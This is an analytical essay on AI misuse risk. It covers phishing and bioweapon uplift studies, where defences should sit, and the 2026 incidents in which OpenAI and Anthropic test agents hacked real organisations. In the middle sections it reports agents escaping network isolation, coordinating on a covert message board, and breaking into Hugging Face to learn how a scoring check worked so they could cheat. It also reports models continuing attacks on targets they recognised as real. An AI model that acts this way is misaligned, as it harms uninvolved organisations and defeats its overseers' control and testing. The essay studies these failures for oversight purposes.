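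The example also makes some generous assumptions. It treats the three stages as independent, but a well-written message may get past the filter more often and may persuade a victim to reassure the bank. If the model also raised the first probability to 0.4 and the last to 0.3, the chance of success would be 0.024, four times the original. Criminals could also send ten times as many messages because the model makes them easier to write. Even with the stricter filter, they would then succeed 60 times in ten thousand messages, where before the model they succeeded 6 times in a thousand. A stricter filter also blocks more honest mail, which harms people who never used the model.

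*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a study of personalised phishing, examines whether the kind of model that writes phishing messages can also improve the filters that catch them. The paper's reasoning is that if language models are good at both attack and defence, defenders may be able to keep pace with attackers. Downstream defence is more likely to work where that is true.

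Controls outside the model are unlikely to prevent harm when no one can step in before it occurs. A fake nude injures the person it shows as soon as it is made. A website can limit the damage by removing copies, but it cannot prevent the initial injury the way a bank can stop a scam by blocking the payment.

Defenders may also adapt too slowly. If criminals send a million messages a month and the email company takes six months to improve its filter, the model in the example causes 36,000 extra frauds in the meantime. The developer could shorten this delay by warning the company before release, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The speed of change is also a reason to repeat old assessments. The group's reassuring result on software flaws predates Astra, and openly available models may soon match Astra's abilities.

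An average also helps little if a single success is catastrophic. With 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.006 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 45%. Doubling the chance per attempt raises it to about 70%. A bank can absorb a few more frauds and learn from them, but if each success were an epidemic, returning to 45% would not make the risk acceptable. Marginal risk measures the change, not whether the starting point was acceptable. For rare disasters, the model and the later defences may both need to be stronger than the comparison alone would suggest.

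### Novices in a real laboratory

An experiment can test the essay's claim that written information is not the main obstacle to bioterrorism. The worry about AI and bioterrorism came largely from written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a researcher on a later trial, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Basing a threat assessment on that score means assuming that a beginner with the model could do much of what an expert does.

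Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 beginners in a physical laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff set goals but gave no technical instruction, and those who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked answers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the study and was consulted on its design, but had no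 authority over the design.

The team's preregistered main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

This result does not rule out an effect from the models. So few people succeeded that the 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have considerably reduced a beginner's chance of success or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates it observed, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

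Hong and colleagues therefore added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that the models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, there is about an 86% chance that the models helped at all, and they are unlikely to have made success much more than two and a half times as likely. People with models also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned test because it was designed after the results were in, but it uses more of the data.

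The participants' experience is consistent with the view that the setting matters. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching. Participants who used the models more did not do better on the one task with enough successes to check this. Over the weeks, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without increasingly believed that models would have helped.

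In a trial on computers, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners written problems relevant to biosecurity. Those who could use models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on most of the tests that allowed the comparison. Both trials measured uplift, but their results were very different because this one did not include laboratory work.

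*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that the need for manual skill protects the public from beginners with chatbots. The study, done for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, re-examined transcripts and notebooks from the Hong trial. The original records suggested that 56 people with models had correctly completed a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer, but only 12 of them, about one in five, went on to succeed at the bench. The notebooks showed that no more than 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench among people with such a plan could have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, which caused some of the failures that had looked like poor manual skill.

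Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a new trial might find more uplift, though that prediction rests on transcripts. MATS's *Active Site*, a notice to prospective research fellows, shows that the organisation behind the Hong trial expected to have data from a new study of novices in 2026, but in November Rodriguez and colleagues still discussed trials with more advanced models as future work. Hong and colleagues had warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were beginners with four hours' training in using AI, and had no specialised biology software built on top of the models. The trial also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, which Narayanan and Kapoor had named among the harder parts of an attack.

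The trial supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how to study risk, because the written scores were poor predictors of what people could do. It gives weaker support to their view that information is not the obstacle, because part of the obstacle was the quality of the advice, which developers are improving.

Even a reliable measure of uplift can't be converted into a measure of risk without an estimate of who might attempt an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The two numbers would be consistent if beginners like those in the study accounted for a quarter of the present risk, since multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles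 the total. The forecasters may have reasoned differently.

### Where it is cheapest to act

Much of this debate is about where to intervene, though both sides often frame it as a question of where risk comes from. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, separates these questions. It explains that supporters of model-level governance want to act during training and release because that may reduce many later misuses at once, and because some output is harmful in itself. Critics reply that such controls do little to prevent harm while burdening research, innovation and competition. The essay finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling but does not try to settle the debate, and instead considers who is best placed to reduce a given harm.

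The essay's method distinguishes a harm, which has happened to someone, from a hazard, which makes future harm more likely. Frontier safety frameworks typically start with a hazard, such as a model's skill at hacking, and then work out how it might hurt people. The essay argues that governments should start with the harm and trace all the conditions that produce it. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities focused on the broken levee and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and a stronger levee did not fix those problems.

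The essay's example is image-based sexual abuse, which means making or sharing intimate images, real or fake, without the consent of the person shown. Several organisations can each do something about it.

| Place to act | Who is well placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Makers of datasets, using victims' organisations' records of known images | One clean-up covers every model trained on the data |
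| Model output | Model developers, with outside help in defining abuse | The output is itself the harm, and developers can filter it |
| Tools and payments | Code-sharing sites and payment companies | They can refuse to serve businesses built on abuse |
| Distribution | Websites and search engines, after a victim's report | They can remove an image whichever tool produced it |

American law already covers the last of these. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images, including fakes, when a victim notifies them. A developer's refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well victims are protected. Model developers can still help, and the essay lists such action as well suited to their abilities.

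In the fraud example, if the three stages were independent, halving the probability of any one would reduce the risk equally, and society might as well choose whichever was cheapest to halve. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to the legal principle of the "least cost avoider", which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. An email provider can stop fraudulent messages from every model and from human writers, whereas a developer can affect only its own model. The developer is better placed to prevent synthetic child abuse images, because it can refuse every request without depriving any honest user. Responsibility is harder to assign for dangerous biology. Refusals inconvenience real researchers, but the possible loss is so large that both the developer and whoever supplies the materials have reason to act.

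The Knight essay objects to working component by component because the stages are not independent. When one company's model refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can switch to another company's model, so the victim is no safer even though the first company has completely removed its own hazard. Downstream controls can also be evaded, since a fraudster blocked by email can use the telephone. In either case the test is whether fewer people get hurt, which neither a refusal rate nor a filter's score measures.

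For the worst cases, frontier-risk researchers reply that rules for particular settings cannot bind criminals or hostile governments, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023. This is true of rules for users but less true of defences at the target, since an email filter works whether or not the sender obeys the law. The reply is stronger for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor use or withdraw the model after release. The Knight essay criticises a narrow focus on models, but it cites research from Britain's AI Security Institute suggesting that controls on training data may work very well against certain harms from open-weight models.

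The people best placed to defend against misuse may not be the ones who should bear the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defences place a great burden on everyone other than developers. For example, because anyone can now fake a realistic video, people have to find new ways of deciding what to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, since developers profit from the beneficial uses, but they see no legal tool for enforcing that duty.

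### Does "AI as Normal Technology" change the argument?

Narayanan and Kapoor widened their argument in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. On misuse, they still argue that a model lacks the context to tell a phishing email from a marketing one, and that the main defences belong downstream. The essay builds this into a general policy of resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them, and it opposes attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted actors.

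The added claim that AI spreads slowly matters here because downstream defence needs time, and the 2024 essay did not explain why defenders would have it. If AI does spread slowly, they may have years to improve filters, train staff and pass laws. But slow adoption by hospitals, banks and government offices is weak evidence of how quickly criminals will adopt AI, since criminals don't have to go through a procurement process. Slow institutions are also slow to protect themselves. A hospital that needs five years to adopt a new system may also need a long time to replace its old, vulnerable software.

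## What do harms before release show about capability and setting?

Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, such as better email filters, address criminals' misuse of released models. In July 2026, during a test of its hacking skills, an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and no criminal was involved. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. These incidents are the strongest evidence frontier-risk researchers have that capable models need oversight before release. But the companies' accounts also describe unsolvable test questions, a misunderstanding with a contractor and an alarm that did not stop the tests, which are the kinds of causes STS scholars look for.

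### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw. As is standard in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model with its own tools, and intended them to work without access to the internet or one another.

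As OpenAI reported in August, some agents reached the internet on 8 July through an internal service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems that Hugging Face runs for its users and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own tests until 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found that the agents had reached no customer content except five datasets apparently related to such tests.

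OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no fee, though they accepted free use of its models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

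The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. They had worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but expected the scoring program to check their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this check worked, and often acknowledged in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task. OpenAI was not running the check, so the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

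### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments from a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

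Of the three models involved, the oldest, Opus 4.7, carried on after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then returned to the conclusion that everything was staged. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, and the company found it only after assembling further records for METR. The same contractor had built the environment, which had the same fault. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe.

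### The case for early oversight

Frontier-risk researchers can argue that only a highly capable model could have attacked Hugging Face. A weaker program fails an unsolvable task, whereas these agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, worked for days, and divided the labour among hundreds of copies.

Events in the days before the attack strengthen this argument. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of the internal software service. The staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and in the first minutes of 8 July an agent reached the internet again. The repair would have stopped an attacker who knew only the old route, but these agents could find new ones.

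OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so rules that apply only when a product goes on the market would not have covered it. This supports Ball's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. Defences outside the laboratories gave some protection. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, after most of them had stopped running, and a public software registry automatically removed the package Mythos 5 had published within about an hour of its publication.

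Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence for "frontier AI" as a category. Its models used basic, well-known methods against poorly protected systems. They had to carry out a long series of steps without help, but that is less demanding than finding unknown flaws, and a moderately skilled person could have done the same damage.

### The laboratory as a setting of use

To find out how well a model can hack, a company has to let it hack something. Researchers give it a task, tools, a time limit and a network, and other staff monitor it. This setup is a deployment context in the sense used by critics who say that safety depends on context, even though the only users are the company's employees. Developers nonetheless present capability tests as something they do before anyone uses a model.

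In *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July, the month of the attack, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a general argument against developers treating good test scores as proof of safety. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book criticising the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless drivers, and AUC is a common measure of a model's performance. Kroll and colleagues draw mainly on safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They count testing arrangements, approval procedures, purchasing and staff incentives as parts of an AI system.

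They set out six lessons from past disasters that organisations keep failing to learn. One is that components can each work correctly and still combine into an unsafe system. The message board is an example. OpenAI had set up the internal software service partly for safety, so that agents could install what they needed without going to the internet. The service did not keep different users' activity separate, and OpenAI had given many agents the same access to it. When agents first left notes for one another there in May, they needed only the permissions OpenAI had given them. They exploited flaws in the service only later, and those flaws were an ordinary component failure.

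The design of the test also mattered. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products permit, and agents with a larger allowance were more likely to join the board. Training contributed too, because some training tasks were accidentally broken and agents earned rewards for getting round the limits to complete them, which made the behaviour more common.

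After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into systems outside its task when it ran with the instructions and software used in the company's products. In preliminary experiments, using these instructions and software could reduce the behaviour to less than 1% of its previous level. Of the results from these incidents, this one supports the STS reading most directly, because a change of setting made such a large difference. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself and has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safer than its laboratory.

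Another of the six lessons is about permanent haste. Kroll and colleagues' examples include the *USS Scorpion*, a submarine lost after the US Navy shortened its overhaul and cut safety work to return it to duty. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents controlled the software service. That looks like haste, but OpenAI's account of that week lists the repairs and mentions no deadline, so schedule pressure is only a guess.

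### Normal accidents

The idea that sound components can make an unsafe system owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents in some systems are "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. The most dangerous systems have parts that interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and processes that leave people little time to intervene. He also criticised engineers who multiply the small chances of separate failures and then ignore the combined risk because the result is tiny.

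OpenAI attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents. Perrow would say that a company running tens of thousands of agents should expect rare combinations. A lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November gives this view some support. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the claim, and it does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this attack the most severe case the company has identified.

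Perrow's theory fits the pace of events less well. OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access around 26 May, so the company had weeks to intervene. The theory also does not easily cover components that look for gaps in the system, which valves and pumps do not do. Kroll and colleagues can partly account for this, because they count people as components and people look for ways round rules. But they also argue that unexpected behaviour in a poorly understood system is "not evidence of inherently new capabilities". In this case, the behaviour did reveal an ability that the designers of the isolation had not allowed for.

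### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger* better explains the slow build-up. The shuttle was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Some engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in such conditions, but the launch went ahead because of pressures at NASA and its contractor. Vaughan called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation departs from its own standards, nothing visibly bad happens, and people come to regard the departure as normal.

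Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

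Whether this was normalisation of deviance depends on why the staff gave that advice. They may have seen similar behaviour before and grown used to it. They may also have known only some of the facts. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or understand its importance. If so, those leaders could not have grown used to it. Kroll and colleagues list scattered knowledge among the causes of poor risk perception, citing the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as their example. The response on 5 July does not look like acceptance either, since staff shut down the service and reported the flaw to its maker.

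Vaughan's idea does not apply to Anthropic's open connection. According to Anthropic, neither it nor its contractor knew about the fault until the July review, so nobody had come to accept it.

### Changing one cause at a time

A simple model with invented figures can show how capability and setting work together. Suppose 1,000 agents face three safeguards. A strong agent has a 1% chance of getting past each one, and a weak agent 0.001%. If agents can share what they learn, all of them can use any method that one finds. The table gives the chance that at least one agent gets past all three.

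| All figures invented | Agents cannot share methods | Agents can share methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | About 0.1% | More than 99.9% |
| Weak model | About one in a trillion | About one in a million |

A breakout is almost certain when agents are strong and can share, and unlikely if they are weaker or cannot share. Asking what percentage of the breakout was due to capability is therefore as useless as asking what percentage of a field's area is due to its length. The practical question is which condition someone can reliably change, and the two companies' experiences suggest different answers.

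The failure of the rebuilt service suggests that isolation a careful engineer thought sufficient in early July would not have held. Perfect isolation would have contained the same model by definition, so it is a less useful comparison. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, yet California's complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped from a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

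Closing the connection would probably have been enough to keep Anthropic's models inside the exercise, since the company found that none of them had deliberately tried to escape. METR, another testing organisation, also reported a mildly reassuring result in August. An initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, though it had yet to publish a fuller account (METR, 2026).

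The evidence about weaker models in the same faulty tests is harder to interpret. Only about 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model already on sale. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of agents with each model, those using the research model were about 19 times as likely to take part. But if 95 of every 100 agents launched used the research model, both groups were equally likely to take part. METR reports only a total in the tens of thousands, because OpenAI withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property. Sharing between agents also complicates the comparison. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a Hugging Face server by reproducing an attack that another agent had already carried out, so a model may do more harm alongside other agents than it could alone.

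Anthropic's incidents come closer to a comparison, because four models of different ages encountered the same fault. The older Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while the newest model stopped. This suggests that a more capable model does not always do more harm, and that its tendency to stop matters as well as its skill. Anthropic warned against firm conclusions because these were isolated incidents, not a controlled experiment. It has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, but the earliest known incident is from January 2026. Earlier models may have been too weak to cause harm, or may never have run in a faulty environment.

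### What the investigators could examine

The terms of METR's investigation left several of these questions open. OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreement limited METR to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, or how well the company had handled the incident. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from the report, although METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR could not run the research model. It had to rely heavily on agents using GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and could not rule out that these agents had misled it about an attack in which copies of the same model had taken part.

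OpenAI asked METR to consider whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the attack. The question was reasonable, and the answer was yes. But blaming a faulty test can make a model look better, just as stressing a model's power can advertise it. Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Anthropic may be right, and it said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Still, critics who suspect companies of exaggerating their models' powers should be equally wary when companies blame the setting.

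According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further by trying to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies deal with its causes, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, asked for access like that of the US government's transport accident investigators. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as its employees have.

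In the California lawsuit, the attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. This argument combines capability and setting, since the more dangerous a company knows its model to be, the harder it is to excuse a careless test. If the case proceeds, the state may obtain internal messages from late June that could explain why the on-call staff let the test continue.

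## Whose expertise decides what counts as a risk?

When OpenAI invited METR to study the attack on Hugging Face, the company chose the dates and the agreement limited the questions. Critics see such arrangements as typical of how experts assess AI risk. Their complaint that developers have too much say combines three independent claims: developers choose which risks to test for, they hold most of the evidence, and a small network of like-minded researchers supplies most of the outside advice.

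### The companies' lists

The best evidence on who chooses the risks comes from the companies' own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies that had kept a promise to publish one after the Seoul summit. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs that process. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

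Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so the low scores reflect the companies' choices as well as how new the field is.

One criterion covers whether a company has a regular process for seeking the public's views on how much risk to accept, and whether it must ever consult regulators. Eleven companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning "relevant high-quality research" and information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public or a regulator.

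The companies set different thresholds for harm. xAI's framework sets its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI considers harm severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would cross xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept. Engineers may be able to estimate how many people an attack would kill, but their training does not equip them to judge how many deaths society should be willing to risk.

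Companies also decide which harms to leave out. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as whether it is severe, measurable, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that builds up slowly and that courts can compensate, such as unfair refusals of credit, would probably fail the last criterion, however many people it affected. Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains why the categories it excludes fail its criteria. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. Other companies, with access to the same research, include some of these dangers.

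The frameworks do little to correct such omissions. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on having a process to look for unknown kinds of risk before release, and the other three scored no more than 10%. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI provided for a team to do this and conceded that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Meta does better after release, since it says it may add entirely new areas of risk.

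For chatbot makers, the raters used their own list of risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control over AI that does its own research. Cohere, whose framework covers everyday harms such as illegal discrimination, scored 10% for coverage. That criterion counts for only 5% of the total, so full marks would have raised Cohere to about 12%, still a poor score but no longer the lowest. Although the raters wanted to hold companies to account, they gave consulting the public or regulators less than 1% of the total. They published their weights, so anyone can make this calculation, and disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

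The ratings assess what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. They still support the claim that developers choose the risks, because the frameworks set the thresholds and safeguards, and the companies publish almost nothing to show that anyone outside had a say in how much risk they accept.

### Changing the rules

Companies that write their own risk frameworks can also change them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. The timing does not prove that Grok 4 was the reason, but xAI gave no public explanation that would rule it out. Google DeepMind's revised framework replaced the names of three internal councils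 with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already posed.

Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had already said in the earlier version that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor developed a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because it reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

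Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic published a long explanation of its change. One argument for flexibility is that rigid commitments can distort the assessment of risk. If a certain test result obliges a company to stop work, its staff have a reason to doubt the test. A company that pauses alone may also let a less careful rival take the lead. These are serious reasons, but Anthropic itself decided how much weight to give them. Under the old policy, its board approved revisions and consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body within the company's structure, and no regulator or member of the public had a vote.

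The episode also shows a benefit of clear written promises, because they let outsiders see what Anthropic had withdrawn. Vague promises are easier to keep, and it is harder to show that a company has broken them. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a later weakening of risk limits is visible only if the limits were set out explicitly.

### What outside testers can see

Suppose an outside researcher wants to know whether a chatbot could help someone attack a water company. Anyone can try the public version, but a refusal is hard to interpret. The model may lack the skill, the developer may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The researcher cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the developer's own staff had already succeeded with the same request.

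A contract with the developer can solve part of the problem by giving the researcher a version of the model without the filters. If that version produces a working attack, the researcher has shown that the model can produce one. But the contract need not give the researcher access to training records, the company's discarded test runs or the discussions in which managers decided how to respond to the result.

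According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that allow more access usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Readers of a company's public account therefore often cannot tell whether bad news has been softened or withheld. In the framework ratings, all twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet its test methods.

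Some of this secrecy is legitimate. A full record of how testers got a model to design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to do the same, and a description of a company's security would help thieves. Brundage and colleagues accept this, so they think publishing more information cannot be enough. They propose letting independent experts see confidential material and report their conclusions.

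Employees can also disclose evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% for encouraging staff to report breaches of their frameworks. Anthropic promised people who report breaches protection from retaliation, and said it would not impose contracts that discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Protected employees may reveal problems that a tester would not know to ask about, if they are willing to come forward.

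Published research does not necessarily fill the gap. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none of ten alignment papers referred to an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, so the problem was not that researchers hid their doubts. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. He also did not compare papers by company staff with papers by academics, so his result applies only to the field as a whole.

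The claim about evidence has the widest support of the three. The frontier-risk researchers who signed the auditing proposal accept it and say outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". Critics and defenders disagree more about which outsiders should do the checking.

### A network and its habits

In STS, an epistemic culture is a community's way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as good evidence. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Ahmed and co-authors, applies the idea to AI safety. It describes a community that grew from the early 2000s around overlapping interests in existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermism gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far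 future.

Ahmed and co-authors studied four ways this community forms and produces knowledge: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that the four reinforce one another. They open with an imaginary computing student who joins a discussion group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while still reading safety papers on the forums that prompted the career choice. At each step the student meets people who already agree about which dangers matter most.

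In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, began funding projects that strengthened the community. The exchange went bankrupt later that year and the fund dissolved, but members of the community had already spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and co-authors conclude that the community therefore still has a voice in debates about AI, and that outsiders need to understand its culture to judge its claims.

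The study is good evidence of a connected community with shared assumptions, but much weaker evidence that this community supplies *most* outside advice. Showing that would require counting who advises companies and governments and comparing the community with other groups. The study deliberately leaves parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers, largely aside. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a commentary from September 2024, cites the study but goes further, describing this culture as driving much of today's research and policymaking. The same commentary quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people, so worry about losing control of machines is decades older than the network that now promotes it.

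Other writers see the same separation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosophical writings of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and says effective altruism heavily influenced its direction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, escaping some of academia's burdens but perhaps losing some of its strengths. For example, researchers can post an idea on a forum within hours, while a journal may take a year to publish it but sends it to a reviewer the author did not choose.

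Author lists give some indication of how small the network is. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI helped to write the framework ratings, the January 2026 proposal for audits and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Ben Bucknall worked on both the report, which summarises the science for governments, and the proposal, which recommends who should check the companies.

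However, these people may not think alike just because they have written together. The proposal has 48 authors from more than 25 organisations, including universities, a product-testing company, a browser maker and a firm that insures AI. One is Dean Ball, who advocates private governance for frontier AI. The evidence suggests that the people who write the main documents often know one another, and that companies and governments could consult a wider range of experts who did not write them.

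### On whose terms?

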